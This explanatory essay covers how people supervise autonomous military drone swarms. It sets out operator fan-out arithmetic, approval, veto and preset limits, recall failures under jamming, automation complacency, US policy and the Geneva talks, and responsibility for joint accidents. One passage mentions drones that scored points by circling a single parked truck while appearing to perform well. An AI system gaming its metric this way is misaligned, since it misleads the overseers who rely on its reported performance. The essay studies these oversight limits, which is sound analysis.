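One person can supervise only a few machines that each need regular attention, but many more if the machines organise themselves and the person watches only the group as a whole. At present, each drone usually needs more than one person. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission with a single small drone involves three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who makes the final decision. At that ratio, 300 drones in the air would occupy 900 to 1,800 people.

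### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can keep working. Researchers estimate it from two times:

fan-out = (time a machine can work alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 10 seconds, the operator can attend to six other drones before the first needs help again. The extra 1 in the formula is the first drone, so the total is seven.

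This is an upper limit because it leaves the operator no idle time. If the operator also needs 5 seconds to recall what each drone was doing, an intervention takes 15 seconds and the fan-out drops to five.

The formula also assumes that the drones need help at regular intervals. If the calls come at random and vary in length, with the same averages, standard queueing theory predicts that each of the seven drones will wait about 16 seconds on average each time it needs help. The operator will still be idle almost a fifth of the time, because the calls come unevenly.

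Jamming can make every drone call the operator at the same time. The last of seven would then wait a minute, and the last of 100 would wait 16 and a half minutes. The number of drones can also change as some fail and others join. A formula with fixed times leaves this out, but *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines it.

### Commanding a group by its goals

An operator can supervise more drones by giving goals and limits to a whole group. Suppose each group of ten receives an area to search, a range of heights and a time to return, and divides the work among its members. If a group can work alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can supervise 11 groups, or 110 drones. The Pentagon is seeking software that lets people give commands at this level through its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator competition.

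Each drone now gets about 33 seconds of the operator's attention per hour, down from more than eight minutes in the first example. The operator no longer sees which drone chose which site, which one relays most of the messages, or how often safety filters prevented a collision. A display might show that a group has searched 90% of its area but not that the other 10% is the ravine where a missing patrol is most likely to be.

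A group that can work alone for a long time may still be failing in ways that the figures on the screen don't show. The drones that earned points by circling one parked truck would appear to be doing very well, so an operator would have no reason to intervene.

### One commander and 100 robots

The main field evidence comes from DARPA's OFFSET programme. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams and colleagues (2023) measured a swarm commander's workload during the programme's final exercise. They collected objective and subjective measurements and used an algorithm to estimate overall workload from five components, including mental, visual and auditory load.

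The commander's estimated workload frequently exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions. Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can deploy 100 robots of different kinds in the real world. This is good evidence that a trained commander can keep a large group working, but weaker evidence that the commander would notice a fault, because an overloaded person can start the next tactic on time and still miss a drone that has drifted away. Experimenters could test this by introducing faults at known times and counting how many the commander notices with groups of 10, 50 and 100 robots.

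A single operator may also depend on a larger team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five roles. The swarm commander followed the situation without directly commanding the swarm, while the swarm operator turned the mission plan into tactics. A "swarm health engineer" monitored the radio network and the condition of individual vehicles, and could take command of a vehicle when the operator asked. The other two roles were field operations officer and support staff. The health engineer handled much of the detail that the operator no longer saw, but the engineer's attention is also limited.

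### Approval, veto and limits

The main forms of human control differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Form of control | What the person decides | What the group decides | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether a proposed action goes ahead | What to propose and when | The action does not happen |
| Supervision with a veto | Which actions to stop | All the other actions | The action goes ahead |
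| Limits set beforehand | The area, time and type of task | Every action within the limits | The group continues until it reaches a limit |

If 100 drones each propose one move to a new search area every minute, and a person needs 10 seconds to approve each move, approving them all takes 17 people. Approving every move gives people the most control, but they see only the moves the drones propose, not the alternatives the drones rejected.

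If proposals go ahead unless someone vetoes them in time, one supervisor could replace the 17, but most proposals would go unread. If reading a proposal takes 5 seconds, the supervisor can check 12 of the 100 proposals each minute, and the other 88 go ahead unchecked. A veto therefore works best when the software can pick out the few unusual proposals, although the software then determines what the supervisor reads.

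An officer who sets limits before a flight doesn't have to make decisions during it. For example, the officer might allow a group of drones to search and relay messages inside a 5-by-3-kilometre box for 40 minutes. The drones can keep to these limits without a radio link, and engineers can test the limits in advance. But the officer's information can become outdated. A rescue helicopter may enter the box after 20 minutes, so shorter time limits are safer when the situation is changing quickly.

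Limits on each drone may also fail to limit the group. If each drone is allowed to transmit 2% of the time, ten drones can use a fifth of a shared radio channel, but 50 can fill it. The officer therefore also needs a limit on the total.

### When the order to stop does not arrive

A veto or a recall is useful only if the message reaches the drones. If each of 50 drones has a 95% chance of receiving a recall, there is about an 8% chance that all of them receive it, and on average two or three carry on. Sending the message three times would raise the chance of reaching all 50 to more than 99% if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. But under jamming, the drones that miss the first message will probably miss the others too.

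The supervisor may not know which drones have received the recall order. A drone that does not reply may have missed it, or may be returning with a broken transmitter. Drones could pass the order to their neighbours, but then an enemy who can forge it could send the whole group home. A partial recall is also dangerous, because the returning drones may include the relay that the others need.

Alternatively, operators could authorise each drone to continue for only two minutes at a time, and it would return if nobody renewed the permission. A drone that lost its link would then travel at most 1.8 kilometres at 15 m/s before turning back. But a jammer could end the mission by cutting the link, so the right choice depends on whether an unsupervised drone or an abandoned mission would do more harm.

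The manufacturer may not be able to stop the machines either. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells US agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects forces from a manufacturer that withdraws its product in a crisis, but it also means a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault has to persuade the government to act.

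### Trusting the machine too much

People who supervise a reliable machine gradually stop checking it, as the Patriot crews of 2003 did when they learned to trust their system. If five of the 500 proposals in a shift are wrong, a supervisor who approves them all without looking is right 99% of the time, and may seem as competent as a colleague who checks, and faster.

Airport security services have a similar problem, because screeners rarely see a real weapon. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of one to the image of a harmless bag to test whether the screener notices. A drone force could test supervisors with false proposals in the same way, as long as the software blocked any that they approved. Each test would take some of the supervisor's limited time.

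Supervisors may also have had little practice doing the work by hand, yet they usually have to take over when the automation has failed, which is when the task is hardest. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a draft Senate defence bill would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". The bill's passage through Congress is uncertain.

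### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires realistic tests and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon has exercised judgment, even if the weapon then operates by itself. The policy therefore does not require a person to approve each action.

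The directive distinguishes weapons that need no further intervention from those that an operator can monitor and halt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023). US policy prohibits neither kind. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating the phrase about human judgement from its 2012 directive without clarifying it. The ambiguity matters more for a group, because a commander who releases 100 machines with one order may have judged the situation of each machine or only that of the group as a whole.

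The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover a scout or relay drone, even if other machines act on its reports. CSIS wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to software that directs many machines. CSIS cites Delta, a Ukrainian system that began as a volunteers' digital map and now combines information from many sensors, helps units tell friend from foe and keeps drones out of one another's way.

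This proposal would bring more of the important decisions under the directive's testing rules, but CSIS describes its scope in two ways. The formal definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS then adds any software agent whose actions can lead to destruction, which could include a program that only updates a map. The narrower formal definition could miss two programs that select and engage targets together when neither could do so alone.

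The directive's 2023 text may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, the White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement.

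Military doctrine is also moving from requiring human approval towards allowing a human veto. The Pentagon approved new guidance on choosing targets in April 2026 but did not announce it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the guidance's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the guidance, a person initiates the action in current practice, but the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The guidance calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

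A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The official was describing present practice and the guidance concerns the future, so the two don't conflict. But the assurance depends on which decisions count as critical. In a large group, a choice that seems minor, such as which drone acts as the relay, can determine what all the others do.

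### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they did not agree to negotiate a treaty, but they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

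Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, attributes the final failure to Russia. The convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block an agreement.

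Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, as Russia and the United States have long maintained, but it does not specify how many machines one person may supervise or how long a group may operate without contact. Supporters of a treaty argue that these weapons create entirely new problems and that technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

Another argument against restrictions is that cautious countries will fall behind. CSIS similarly argues for starting experiments now, saying that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from each use. But CSIS also says in the same study that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on the drone itself, though Russia has come closest. That makes the need to experiment less urgent, although Russia could still be gaining useful experience from partial autonomy.

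The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Since 2021, it has recommended limits on the area, duration and scale of their use, and supervision that lets people intervene in time. The treaty's effect on swarms would depend heavily on whether "unpredictable" refers to each machine or to the group, because every drone might be predictable by itself and still take part in a cascade that nobody foresaw.

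The Red Cross regretted the outcome in Geneva and pointed out that a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations. That committee can decide by majority vote. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as other groups of states did for the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. This would avoid a Russian veto, but the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons might bind many countries without changing how the largest forces use them.

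### When no single decision caused the harm

Responsibility is hardest to assign when several machines together cause an accident. Suppose a supply drone and a search drone from two allied armies meet above a road. Both climb to avoid each other, collide and fall on an ambulance. Each drone followed its tested rule, and the officers who approved the flights had no reason to expect a collision.

One common test of causation is to ask what would have happened without each drone. If removing either of two drones would have prevented an accident, then by this test each caused all the harm. In another accident, two drones might wrongly report that a bridge is safe, when either report alone would have been enough to send a convoy across. Removing one report would have changed nothing, so by the same test neither drone caused the harm. Marginal contribution can be a useful reward for training a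 team, but it counts the harm twice in the first case and not at all in the second.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging each drone's marginal contribution over every order in which the drones could join the group. In both accidents, it assigns each drone half the harm. This might help two armies divide the cost of compensation, but it does not identify who was at fault. A drone that followed a sensible rule could receive the same share as one whose designers had ignored a known danger.

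States are responsible under international law for the conduct of their armed forces, whether or not a person chose each action. Individual criminal responsibility is harder to establish because it usually requires intent or knowledge. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a crime by a sufficiently autonomous weapon, because its designers and commander would not control its choices and punishing the machine would be meaningless.

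This argument is less convincing when people could have foreseen the danger. A commander who releases 500 drones after tests with only eight has made a decision that others can judge, even if the commander could not predict which two drones would collide. After one collision, similar ones are easier to foresee, so a commander who changes nothing is more to blame for the next.

Another danger is that the nearest person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A supervisor with 33 seconds an hour for each drone could easily end up in this position. Still, it can be fair to blame the person in charge. The investigators of the USS Gettysburg shooting blamed the captain as well as failures elsewhere.

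Armed forces can make responsibility clearer by deciding before a mission who answers for the systems operating together. One officer might have to approve every group of systems that uses an area, including allied ones. That officer would need to know which software versions the groups were running and be able to keep groups out. Otherwise, the officer could be blamed for an accident, but having one in charge would not make accidents less likely.

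Investigators also need records of messages, orders and interventions by the safety filters, all timestamped by accurately synchronized clocks. If two drones react to each other within a tenth of a second but their clocks differ by half a second, investigators cannot tell from the records which moved first.

Allies can pay compensation before investigators have settled this. Under NATO's 1951 agreement on forces stationed in one another's countries, the countries involved split the cost of some damage equally when it is impossible to tell which force caused it. Allies could extend this rule to accidents between their machines. But equal shares would give each army less reason to make its machines safer, because its partner would pay half the cost of the accidents they cause.
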